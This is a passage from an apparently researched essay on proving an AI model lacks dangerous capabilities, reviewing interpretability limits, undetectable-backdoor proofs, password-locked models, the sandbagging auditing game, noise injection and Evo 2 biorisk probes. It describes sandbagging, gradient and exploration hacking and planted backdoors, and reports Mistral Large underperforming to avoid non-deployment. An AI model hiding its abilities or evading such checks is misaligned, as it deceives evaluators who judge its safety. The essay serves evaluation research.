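Running the model on the reconstructions alone shows how much this matters. Barez and colleagues describe such an experiment on a fairly small model with 18 layers. It used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders but reconstruct the output of some of the model's components instead of a single activation. When the reconstructions replaced those components, the model's most likely next token matched the original model's on only about 50% of prompts. Researchers can get an exact match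 on a particular prompt, but only by adding the errors back in and copying some of the original model's internal values.

The features can also fail to activate when they should. In one example of what researchers call absorption, a feature for words that start with S did not activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" activated in its place. Similarly, a feature that seemed to represent dangerous viruses might stay inactive on the virus the tester cared about if that virus had its own feature.

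Different training runs also produce different features. If researchers train two sparse autoencoders on the same activations and change only the random starting point, the two often share fewer than half of their features. Common, clear features tend to reappear, while rare and context-specific ones vary a lot. This is a problem for assessing dangerous capabilities, since the relevant knowledge is likely to be rare in the training data. Two teams could inspect the same model with the same method and reach opposite conclusions about whether it has a feature for some toxin.

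Barez and colleagues suggest repeating the training and reporting how stable the features are, which would at least reveal the disagreement between runs. Repetition takes more computing power, and it would still miss any feature that no run recovers.

### Studying a stand-in

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are simplified stand-ins for the model, or parts of it, that researchers study because they are easier to understand. But a stand-in can reproduce what the model does without doing it in the same way, which Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem.

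Two computer programs can both multiply numbers up to 100, one by long multiplication and the other by looking up answers in a table. Someone who found no table in the first program would be wrong to conclude that the second has none. Likewise, a mechanism for deception could be missing from the stand-in but present in the real model. Barez and colleagues say that researchers who study the stand-in can conclude only that they did not find the mechanism there, which is far from a useful guarantee.

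Researchers can test a stand-in by changing a feature in it, making the corresponding change in the real model, and checking whether both outputs change in the same way. This test is reasonable but covers only the features and inputs that somebody tries. Barez and colleagues would also like a theory that puts an upper limit on how much the stand-in's internal computations can differ from the real model's for a given quality of reconstruction. They describe this as a promising research direction, so nobody can rely on it yet.

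Even very small networks have proved hard to explain completely. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how networks trained on group operations (the rules by which symmetries combine) compute their answers. In 2024, a second team argued that this account was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 a third team showed that both were incomplete. These networks performed a single mathematical task that the researchers fully understood, whereas a large language model performs an unknown number of tasks, most of which nobody has specified.

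### Three standards for a scientific claim

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) want interpretability to become part of model evaluation, but they say its claims must first meet three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method identifies the same mechanism across runs and under small changes. It is predictive if it specifies what the model will do in untested conditions.

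They score four families of methods, two of which are new here. Concept bottleneck models are networks that must base their predictions on concepts named by experts. Attention methods are used to examine which parts of a text a model draws on as it processes each word.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
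| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. The scores are judgements, and readers could dispute individual entries. But Lee and colleagues advocate interpretability, so they have no obvious reason to be harsh.

One of their examples shows why prediction is important. A model is translating an English sentence about a doctor whose gender isn't given. It has to choose a gender in Spanish, and it chooses the masculine. Researchers find a neuron that causes this choice. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might then represent "doctor", which would mean the model is biased, or "man", which would not. Both descriptions fit all the training data. They lead to different predictions only for sentences about women who are doctors or men who are not.

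A similar failure has occurred in a real model. Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on activations from chats and found a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over when the model read ordinary web text. A tester who concluded from an inactive feature that a model would not refuse might be right only for the kind of text used to train the autoencoder.

Someone who claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability is predicting that no prompt will elicit it, including the prompts nobody has tried. The prediction can be proved wrong, most obviously by getting the model to do the dangerous task. So a tester who has inspected a model and found nothing still has good reason to run behavioural tests.

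### Why one leading team changed course

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why its mechanistic interpretability team moved away from reverse-engineering networks completely. The team now tries to solve specific safety problems, starts with the simplest methods available, and judges progress by results on concrete tasks.

The team was disappointed by the progress of the more ambitious work, including its own. Near-complete understanding still seemed far off. Reconstructions of activations had significant errors, which showed "no signs of going away". When researchers disable one component of a model, others can compensate, so causal tests don't give clear results. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviours that now matter most, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning, and agents that use tools in complicated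 environments.

Sparse autoencoders particularly disappointed the team, which had expected a classifier built on a few readable features to work better than others on unfamiliar data. It mostly did not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's decision, Nanda (2025) says that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations researchers had not thought of. When they already know which concept they want to detect or change, simpler tools such as linear probes and steering do better.

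This makes it somewhat harder to show that a model lacks a capability. The method that can find unexpected things has unstable features and leaves a lot unexplained, while the simpler and more accurate methods work only for concepts that someone has already specified. A tester can use both kinds of method, but neither makes up for the other's main weakness.

Nanda thinks the field focused too narrowly on the hope of understanding a model so fully that people could "say for sure there's no deception there". Deception is an obvious reason to look inside a model, because internal activity might be much harder to fake than answers. But even if a model does not try to hide anything internally, researchers who want to rule out deception have to know that they have not overlooked the relevant mechanism, and they have no complete description of the model to check against. It is unclear whether understanding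 99% of the computation would be enough, or how anyone would know they had reached 99%. Finding evidence of deception is a more realistic goal, since one convincing example is enough.

This argument is against relying on interpretability alone. Nanda still wants researchers to use it to investigate suspicious behaviour, such as a model leaving a security flaw in important code, where the flaw might be deliberate or the result of confusion. The Google DeepMind team likewise says it cannot rule out that the ambitious approach will succeed and doesn't want that work to stop.

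### Backdoors that full access cannot reveal

Better tools would still have limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some hidden behaviour is infeasible to detect even for someone who can see the whole network.

Their example is a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with the secret key get an application approved by making a tiny change to it, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested. The classifier works well when the bank tests it on ordinary applications.

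If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, the company can plant such a backdoor in any model. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message came from the right sender. It responds only to inputs that carry a valid signature, and nobody can feasibly forge one without the key.

The more surprising result covers a bank that also receives the weights and the training data. Let h be a classifier that an honest company would have produced and h̃ the one with the backdoor. Now take any test D that inspects a classifier and outputs 1 if it suspects a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every D that runs in a feasible amount of time,

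|Pr[D(h̃) = 1] − Pr[D(h) = 1]| is negligible.

The test flags honestly trained classifiers almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. To plant the backdoor, the company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses. Telling these numbers apart from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, so even showing them to the bank does not reveal the backdoor.

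The proof for full access covers only two simple kinds of classifier, one based on an older method called random Fourier features and the other a network with a single hidden layer between the input and the output. Neither is much like a language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same full-access problem for networks with many layers.

The proof also assumes a dishonest trainer who controls the randomness. A bank that supplied its own random numbers, and could verify that the company had used them, would defeat this attack. The planted behaviour is also simple, since a slightly altered input changes a classification. Hiding the ability to carry out a long biological or cyber task might be much harder, because the network would have to contain all the computation that the task requires. The theorem is about detection, so it doesn't rule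 out disabling a backdoor that nobody has found. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to the inputs can do this if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are. They leave open whether the backdoors that cannot be detected even with full inspection would also survive further training.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) examines a more common attack, in which the attacker only adds mislabelled examples to the training data. The model then has to learn from examples which inputs are triggers. If a training procedure can learn this rule from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender who has as many can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attack fails. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters fit this pattern. When the rule was simple, the attacker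 and the defender both succeeded, and when it was cryptographically hard, neither did better than chance.

Kaneko's result is encouraging, but it does not help much in showing that a model lacks a capability. It concerns reconstructing the rule behind a backdoor, which requires labelled examples of triggers. A tester who had those examples would already know that something was wrong, so the result does not help detect whether a backdoor exists.

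If the cryptographic assumptions hold, these results together rule out any efficient inspection method that works on every network from every trainer. They are much less relevant to a company inspecting a model it trained itself. Besides hiding backdoors, a trainer can also train a model so that internal detectors fail.

### How much do the replies restore?

Barez and colleagues describe the main limits of mechanistic analysis as "open challenges but not fundamental barriers". This is plausible for some of them, because researchers can train larger dictionaries, describe features automatically, and design models that are easier to understand. Better tools are less likely to help with properties that nobody thought to look for, and they cannot help with backdoors of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues construct. The Google DeepMind team's disappointing results over a few years are some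 evidence against expecting quick progress on the reconstruction error, but they come from one approach and do not show that every approach will fail.

Researchers can also deal with unstable features by changing the model itself. Barez and colleagues describe work on fine-tuning a language model together with its sparse autoencoder to push the feature directions towards right angles with one another. Each activation then has only one description in terms of features, and researchers can recover those features reliably.

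Anything researchers learned this way would apply to the altered model, not the original, so a developer would have to release the altered one. Google DeepMind's team sees some progress on models that are interpretable by design, but no sign that the techniques will become cheap enough to use for the most capable models.

A different reply is that inspection does not have to be reliable to be worth doing. Suppose that, before any testing, there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous capability. Behavioural tests would detect it 80% of the time, a probe would detect it only half the time, and neither ever raises a false alarm. If the behavioural tests find nothing, the chance that the model has the capability falls to

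(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%.

If this rather poor probe also finds nothing, and its errors are independent of the tests' errors, the chance falls by half, to 1.1%.

The calculation depends heavily on the errors of the probe and the behavioural tests being independent. If the probe misses exactly the cases that the tests miss, the figure stays at 2.2%. Some causes of error affect only one method. For example, a model that recognises a test and deliberately underperforms may still have the relevant information in its activations. Other causes affect both methods. If the testers never thought of a threat, they will not have written questions about it or trained a probe for it. Inspection is therefore most useful as a second check when the main worry is that a model is deliberately underperforming, and least useful when it is that the testers have overlooked something.

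### What finding would support a claim of absence?

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined and with what tools. For example, researchers should say that they found no mechanism for deception among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores, which estimate how much each component contributes to an output, rather than that the model has no such mechanism. This wording is more honest, but a developer deciding whether to release the model also has to know how much the other 90% of components matter.

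A stronger case would identify information that a model must represent to do the dangerous task by any method. If the model does not represent that information, it cannot do the task unaided. The example of a user's politics worked well because it had such a requirement, but for most dangerous capabilities it is difficult to name one.

The testers would then have to show that their method finds the information when it is there. They could take similar models, train the capability into some of them, and see whether colleagues who have not been told which ones have it can identify them using the method. Google DeepMind describes a similar exercise, in which one group of researchers gave a model a hidden goal and another group tried to discover it.

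Such exercises face the same statistical limit as behavioural tests. If a method finds the planted capability in 20 models out of 20, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the value of m for which

(1 − m)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives m ≈ 14%.

So a method with a perfect record on 20 models could still miss the capability about one time in seven. The planted capabilities might also be easier to find than natural ones, which may have been the case in the model that wrote insecure code.

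Finally, the testers could try to teach the model the task. If the model lacks the underlying knowledge, fine-tuning it on a few examples should not make it perform well on problems outside those examples. If it does perform well on them, most of the ability was probably there already and the testers missed it when they inspected the model.

Evidence of this kind could support a narrow claim, for example that a model has no usable knowledge of a particular family of viruses. It would be much harder to gather for a broad skill such as planning a cyber attack, which draws on abilities that the developer wants the model to have anyway.

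## Can hidden ability be found without looking inside?

The strongest alternative to interpretability is training. If testers fine-tune a model on a task and it still does badly, they have good evidence that it cannot do the task, and getting this evidence requires no interpretability. The strength of the evidence depends on the kind of training. In a 2023 post on when to trust evaluations, Hubinger considers what a model would have to do to keep its score low under each kind.

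If the testers do not train the model at all, it only has to notice the test and give wrong answers.

In supervised fine-tuning, the testers train the model on correct examples. They might write several hundred biology questions, train the model on a random half, and test it on the other half. To keep its score low, the model would have to manipulate its own training, which is called gradient hacking. Hubinger expects models to be unable to do this until they are well beyond human ability, unless developers make it easy, for example by letting a model edit its own weights.

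For some tasks, people can recognise success but cannot produce it, so they have no correct examples to train the model on. They can instead use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training reinforces the successful ones. But if the model never succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. Deliberately avoiding success in this way is called exploration hacking. Hubinger suggests starting with supervised fine-tuning on whatever weaker examples people can write, so that some attempts succeed.

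Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, calls a broader version of this idea the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis. It holds that if people can check whether a model has done a task, they can train it to do the task as well as it can, except in unusual cases. If it is true, testers could trust their results even for a model working against them, but they would have to identify the exceptions in advance.

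In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the AI safety group Redwood Research is more worried about ordinary failures than about gradient hacking. A model might do best with a strategy that no human would use. If it does, training it to imitate human demonstrations would understate its ability. The model might also need more examples than anyone has. In *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*, Redwood is highly uncertain about how hard it will be to prevent sandbagging. It expects training to work easily in some domains and sees little hope in others.

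### Password-locked models

Researchers can test whether a method recovers hidden ability only on models whose hidden ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) used models that did a task well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise did it about as well as a much weaker model. The researchers measured the full ability with the password, then tried to recover it without the password.

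The main tasks were programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When the answers were long, fine-tuning on a single correct example often restored most of the hidden performance. Restoring it on the multiple-choice exam took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a page of working.

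Training on one kind of locked problem usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password. But training on a task that had never been locked was not very effective at unlocking the locked ones.

When the researchers trained the locked models on answers from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed well below their true ability, no matter how many examples the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their own finding weakens the conclusions of such tests.

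Reinforcement learning also often worked, but less reliably. On mathematics, the locked model's early attempts were so bad that training had almost nothing to reinforce. The model had no strategy for resisting training, so this was not exploration hacking.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared more methods. Prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities but steering failed, and only fine-tuning worked on programming, according to a later paper, *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026). *The Elicitation Game* recommended fine-tuning.

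These results are encouraging for the training approach, but a password is a simple trigger. A model that sandbagged in pursuit of its own goals might do so in a more complicated way, and its hidden ability might be harder to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues tested a small part of this concern with toy models. Abilities hidden from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to recover as abilities hidden later, though the number was still small.

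### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to release the weights of a model called gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with skilled engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss as this attacker would.

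First they trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero. For biology, they gave it a web browser and used reinforcement learning to train it on expert questions and on laboratory protocols containing deliberate errors. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles where the solver has to find a hidden piece of text.

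The biology training raised the model's scores considerably, partly because the model stopped refusing questions. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained model beat the experts' score of about 20%. It still did worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though OpenAI had made training data specifically for that task. Wallace and colleagues also compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, an OpenAI model the company had judged to be below its High threshold. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and lower on the other three. The two were about level on tests by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

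The cybersecurity training hardly helped. The improvement on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Supervised fine-tuning and other methods added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching open-source code in private could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

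OpenAI released the model partly because of these results. The evidence that it lacked significant new capabilities came from training and behavioural tests, without interpretability. Wallace and colleagues claimed only that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available, but would not significantly advance the frontier. They also noted that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability, because their training sets were small, their tools were simple, they had no examples of undiscovered flaws in real software, and they did not restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

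The study also relied mainly on reinforcement learning. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that models built to resist reinforcement learning could do so on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Supervised training on correct examples soon recovered the ability, and adding noise to the weights revealed the resistance. There is no sign that gpt-oss resisted its training. Supervised fine-tuning did not help on the cybersecurity tasks either, so a real lack of ability is the more likely explanation there.

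### The auditing game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute and two partners, is the most direct comparison of behavioural, internal and training-based methods. One team prepared five models, and a second team of three or four people had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what, without knowing how many were.

Two of the five models were hiding ability. Cedar underperformed on almost everything, and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges. The other three, Baobab, Maple and Yew, did not underperform, but the first team had given two of them odd behaviors to confuse the investigators. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Yew was a copy of the investigators' small trusted reference model, with added layers that did nothing.

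In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. Of the five models, they classified only Oak correctly, as sandbagging. They gave all three honest models, including Yew, a more than 90% chance of sandbagging, and concluded that only Cedar, the other sandbagging model, was fit to deploy. The rules may have encouraged extreme answers, since the team could win only by giving every sandbagging model at least a 90% chance of sandbagging and every honest one at most 50%.

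In the second phase they had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. They classified two of the five correctly. Their estimate rose from 25% to 96% for Cedar and fell from 91% to 49% for Maple. They were still wrong about Baobab and Yew, and they now wrongly thought Oak was probably honest. They had run out of time to train Oak on the one task where it was sandbagging.

| Method | Result on the two sandbagging models | False alarms |
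|---|---|---|
| Reading the models' answers and reasoning | Found nothing on Cedar, some suspicion of Oak | Frequent |
| Trying different prompts | 8-point gain on Oak, little on Cedar | Frequent, since honest models often gained as much |
| Getting a model to give itself away | Nothing useful | Honest models did so about as often |
| Probes for deception | Clear signal on Cedar, none on Oak | Double negatives set them off |
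| Training on one correct answer to the same task | Full recovery on Cedar, and on Oak when tried after the game | Gains of 10 points on an honest model and the reference model |
| Training on a different task | Large gains on Cedar, almost none on Oak | The reference model also improved |
| Training the model not to refuse | No gains | No gains |

The probes were arguably the best method in the first phase. To build them, the investigators told each model to play an honest or a dishonest character, recorded its activations, and trained a linear probe to tell the two apart. Cedar's probe scores were high across many tests, and no other model's scores rose as consistently. The investigators did not rely on this result because they could not tell whether the probe had detected deception or something else. Their caution was reasonable, since the same kind of probe also reacted to Baobab's grammar.

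After the game, when the answers were known, the researchers tried other internal methods. Probes trained on sandbagging did about as well as the deception probes and also missed Oak. Sparse autoencoders found suspicious-looking features in Cedar and Oak, but also in the original model, which was not sandbagging. The most active features in Cedar and Oak included ones for hedging, refusal and programming errors. On the same tests, the original model's most active feature was one for refusing unethical requests, although it refused nothing. The researchers disagreed about whether sparse autoencoders would have helped.

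It is unclear whether the game overstated or understated how well interpretability works. The first team was not allowed to train its models against internal detectors, which made detection with probes easier. But Cedar and Oak may have had no real conception of themselves as underperforming, so probes may have had less to detect than in a model that had decided to deceive its testers. Five models are also too few to estimate how often any method works.

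Training on one correct answer recovered the hidden performance every time. Its false alarms are a problem for detecting sandbagging, but not for measuring what a model can do, because an evaluator can use the higher score. When Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, its earlier score had understated what a user might get out of it, whatever the reason. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers focus on removing any sandbagging by training, which may be easier than detecting it.

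It is still useful to detect deliberate hiding, because a model that hid its abilities on purpose would give its developer reason to distrust it in other ways. A higher score after training would not show that the hiding was deliberate.

### How much does an alarm prove?

Even a good detector can be hard to interpret when sandbagging is rare. Take a made-up detector that catches 90% of sandbagging models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, and suppose that before the test there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging. If the detector raises no alarm, the chance falls to

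(0.05 × 0.1) / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 0.6%.

If it does raise an alarm, the chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05) ≈ 49%.

If 100 of 2,000 models are sandbagging, the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 1,900, so slightly more than half of its alarms are false. Of the 1,815 models it does not flag, only 10 are sandbagging.

A detector like this is therefore much more reliable when it finds nothing than when it raises an alarm. An alarm would still be a good reason to run a second test. If a second detector were equally accurate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, a second alarm would raise the chance that the model is hiding an ability to about 94%.

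The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 5%, and nobody knows what that figure should be. An alarm would raise the chance to only 15% if the starting figure were 1%, but to 82% if it were 20%.

Some real detectors have error rates in this region, and not all of them need access to the model's internals. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates a test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the pattern of answers. One check looks for patterns that do not fit, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. With the threshold set to flag 10% of honest runs, it caught 90% of runs in which a model underperformed on chosen topics, but only 35% of runs in which it underperformed evenly across all topics. A second check compares the model's score on 40 questions with its earlier record. Together, the two checks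 caught 94–97% of sandbagging runs.

If the two checks together also flagged 10% of honest runs, then an alarm would raise the chance of sandbagging from the same 5% to about 33%, and a clear result would lower it to about 0.3%. The pair's true false-alarm rate may be higher, since each check adds its own errors. These models were also sandbagging because they had been prompted to. The second check only works with an earlier record from when the model was not sandbagging, and a new model that has underperformed since its first test has no such record.

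### Adding noise to the weights

Noise injection alters a model without training or interpreting it. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added small random numbers to a model's weights and ran the test again. This should lower the score of a model that isn't sandbagging. In a sandbagging model, the noise may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before it destroys the ability itself, raising the score.

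They increased the noise in 100 small steps, repeated this with five different sets of random numbers, and calculated an improvement ratio,

φ = m / b,

where b is the score without noise and m is the best score with it. A model that goes from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5.

The ratios were mostly between 1.0 and 1.1 for honest models, and ranged from about 1.2 to above 10 for models prompted to underperform. Using only these ratios, a simple classifier distinguished the two groups with 96% accuracy on models it had not been trained on.

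The largest ratios are less impressive than they look. A ratio above 10 requires a starting score below 10%. Random guessing on a multiple-choice test with four options would score 25%, so noise that only scrambled the answers would also have raised the score.

A stronger result came from Mistral Large, a model with about 120 billion parameters. Nobody told it to underperform, but while looking for the test files it found a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then got 67% on 30 school mathematics problems. With the right noise it got all 30 right, which scrambled answers cannot explain, and its reasoning no longer mentioned deployment.

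Later results are mixed. In the auditing game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 on tasks where it was not, a difference too small to rely on. Le and colleagues added noise to eleven password-locked models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and recovered at most 3% of the hidden performance. Tice and colleagues had succeeded with two password-locked models, so the method may depend on how a model hides its ability.

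The method may also work less well on harder tasks. *What Lies Beyond Perception* predicts that the gain from noise will shrink when a task takes more layers of processing, because the noise then damages more of the ability as well as the concealment. Tice and colleagues had a similar worry about difficult programming tasks. Adding noise takes little enough effort to be worth trying, but testers can learn very little from a score that stays low.

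### Does editing activations do better than fine-tuning?

*The Elicitation Game* found that steering failed where fine-tuning worked, which counted against interpretability. Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how it was done. Adding a fixed amount of a direction to an activation may push it too little or too far, so they instead set the activation's position along that direction to the value it has when the model answers honestly.

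The direction v is a difference between average activations, as in the film-review example, but here between honest and sandbagged answers and scaled to a length of 1. If t is the position along v in the honest case, the edited activation is

h − (h·v)v + tv.

The second term removes the current position and the third puts in the honest one.

In one small model, the activation's position along the direction was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was honest. As the researchers moved the activation from the first value to the second, accuracy stayed low until about 31 and then jumped. Removing the direction often fails because it sets the position to zero, which in this model is still on the locked side.

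The method recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance in each of the eleven models when it made edits at five layers, chosen by testing which helped most. (A figure above 100% means the model did better than it did with the password.) Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%. The method also recovered 99% and 94% in two of the password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% in a third.

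This is a success for interpretability, but the method only matches fine-tuning. Its advantages are that it doesn't change the weights, needs no correct answers, and shows roughly where in the network the ability is suppressed. In models with hidden ability in more than one subject, a direction found with school science questions also recovered the ability to answer questions about hazardous biology. Testers might therefore be able to look for a dangerous ability without writing dangerous examples.

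But the method needs a few answers that are known to be honest. In the experiments, the researchers had the password, and two to five pairs of honest and sandbagged answers were enough. When they did not use the password, the method recovered only about 28% of the hidden performance. A direction also works only for the kind of sandbagging it came from. A direction taken from a model prompted to underperform recovered almost nothing from a password-locked model. Testers who suspect a new model of sandbagging would not know which kind they were dealing with.

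Editing activations recovered none of the ability hidden in a hardened type of hiding model, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, although the password still brought the ability back. So fine-tuning can fail even with correct examples, and in this case interpretability did no better.

Other researchers are working on similar edits. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) targets attention heads, which carry information between different parts of a text. It sets aside 400 exam questions for supervision and tuning. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) acknowledges an objection to all such methods, that anyone with enough access to edit a model's activations could usually fine-tune the model instead.

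### Where training falls short

Training can teach the ability it was supposed to reveal. In the auditing game's tic-tac-toe task, most of the models won or drew nearly every time after seeing one winning game, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could repeat the ones they had seen. The effect was less extreme for Oak. Its password improved its score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, but training on one correct example improved it by about 35, so much of the gain from training was probably not hidden ability.

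How much this matters depends on what access people will have to the model. If the developer plans to publish the weights, attackers can train the model too, so OpenAI was right to count whatever its own training added. If the public will only be able to send prompts, the higher score after training may overstate the danger, and the developer might restrict a model that was safe enough.

The amount of training gives some indication of whether fine-tuning uncovered a hidden ability or taught a new one. Research that the UK AI Security Institute lists among its work found that 16 steps of fine-tuning or fewer could undo the best methods for removing harmful knowledge. That is probably too little training to teach the knowledge from scratch, so most of it probably survived the removal. The same research found that attacks which alter a model give conservative estimates of what new prompting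 attacks will achieve. These estimates tend to be too high, which is usually better in a safety test than being too low.

A more serious limitation is that someone has to be able to write correct examples, which may be slow, dangerous or impossible for a laboratory protocol or a long piece of research. The examples also have to come from the right task, as Oak showed. Taylor and colleagues add that training a reasoning model on another model's demonstrations could disrupt its own way of reasoning and lower its score. When no one can write good examples, testers have to use reinforcement learning instead. If no one can reliably judge the results, they have to hope that training on other tasks will carry over.

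Interpretability is most likely to help when training examples are lacking. A deception probe needs no correct answers to the dangerous task, and in the auditing game it picked out Cedar before anyone had trained that model. But it could not measure how capable Cedar was, and it missed Oak. At present, probes are more useful for choosing which models and tasks to investigate further than for replacing training.

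Finally, many outside evaluators can't fine-tune a model because they have neither its weights nor a service through which the developer trains it on their examples. This is a weak argument for interpretability, because reading activations usually requires at least as much access. A developer could fine-tune the model or add noise to its weights on evaluators' behalf without showing them anything inside it. Evaluators who can only send prompts are limited to behavioural checks such as those from item response theory.

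## What does looking inside add for biological risk?

In biology, researchers have already used a model's activations to show that a low test result was misleading. The model, Evo 2, learned to predict the next letter of a genome, much as a language model predicts the next token. To reduce the risk of publishing the weights, its developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. In their tests, Evo 2 was very poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, and they reported this as evidence that it had learned little about those viruses.

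Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, checked this conclusion with both a probe and fine-tuning.

### The case of Evo 2

The test used 16 sets of laboratory measurements on viruses that infect humans. Each set records how well many mutated versions of a viral protein perform in an experiment. To get predictions from Evo 2, Wei and colleagues ran it on each mutated sequence and added up the log probabilities it gave to the letters:

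S = Σ log P(xⱼ | x₁, …, xⱼ₋₁).

A model that has learned what working viral sequences look like should assign a low probability to a damaging mutation and give the mutated sequence a lower S. The researchers compared the order of the S scores with the order of the measurements using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match exactly and about 0 if they are unrelated. The researchers ignored the correlation's sign, so even random guesses would average slightly above zero.

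Evo 2 looked almost useless by this output score, with an average correlation of 0.034. Wei and colleagues then fitted a linear probe to its activations, using 5,600 mutations whose effects were known, and tested the probe on 148,505 others. The probe reached a correlation of 0.159 without any change to the model. In a separate experiment, they fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes for 2,000 steps, which raised the output score's correlation to 0.164. Both results are close to those of ESM 2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

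The researchers fitted the same kind of probe to Llama 3.1 8B, a language model not trained on genomes, to see how much of this came from the probe itself. Evo 2's probe did 52.8% better, which implies a score of about 0.10 for the Llama probe.

Correlations this small are easier to understand as the share of pairs of mutations that the method would put in the right order. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. The conversion assumes that the scores and measurements both follow a roughly bell-shaped pattern.

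| Method | Correlation with experiment | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Evo 2's output score | 0.034 | 51% |
| Probe on Llama (control) | about 0.10 | 53% |
| Probe on unmodified Evo 2 | 0.159 | 55% |
| Evo 2's output score after fine-tuning | 0.164 | 55% |

The control did better than Evo 2's own output score, so much of the probe's advantage came from the labelled examples, which the output score did not use. The gap between 0.10 and 0.159 is better evidence that Evo 2 had learned something relevant to viruses from the genomes in its training data.

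The second test concerned virulence, measured by the dose of an influenza virus that kills half the mice. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on 37 cases and tested it on the other 332. At the best layer, its predictions had a correlation of 0.46 with the measurements, explaining about a fifth of the variation. Picking the best layer inflates the result a little, but the researchers did the same for the Llama control, and Evo 2 still did 77% better.

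This test had no output score to correct, because Evo 2 produces DNA letters and cannot state how deadly a virus is. Fine-tuning on influenza genomes soon made the model much better at predicting influenza sequences, but it improved the virulence probe by only about 5%. So a tester could not have used the model's accuracy at predicting sequences to judge what it had learned about virulence. This test is a stronger argument for inspection than the mutation test.

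The practical danger is still small. Wei and colleagues describe the correlation for mutations as modest and the model's capabilities as limited and "not readily exploitable for malicious purposes". They studied virulence only in influenza A and examined only one filtered model, Evo 2.

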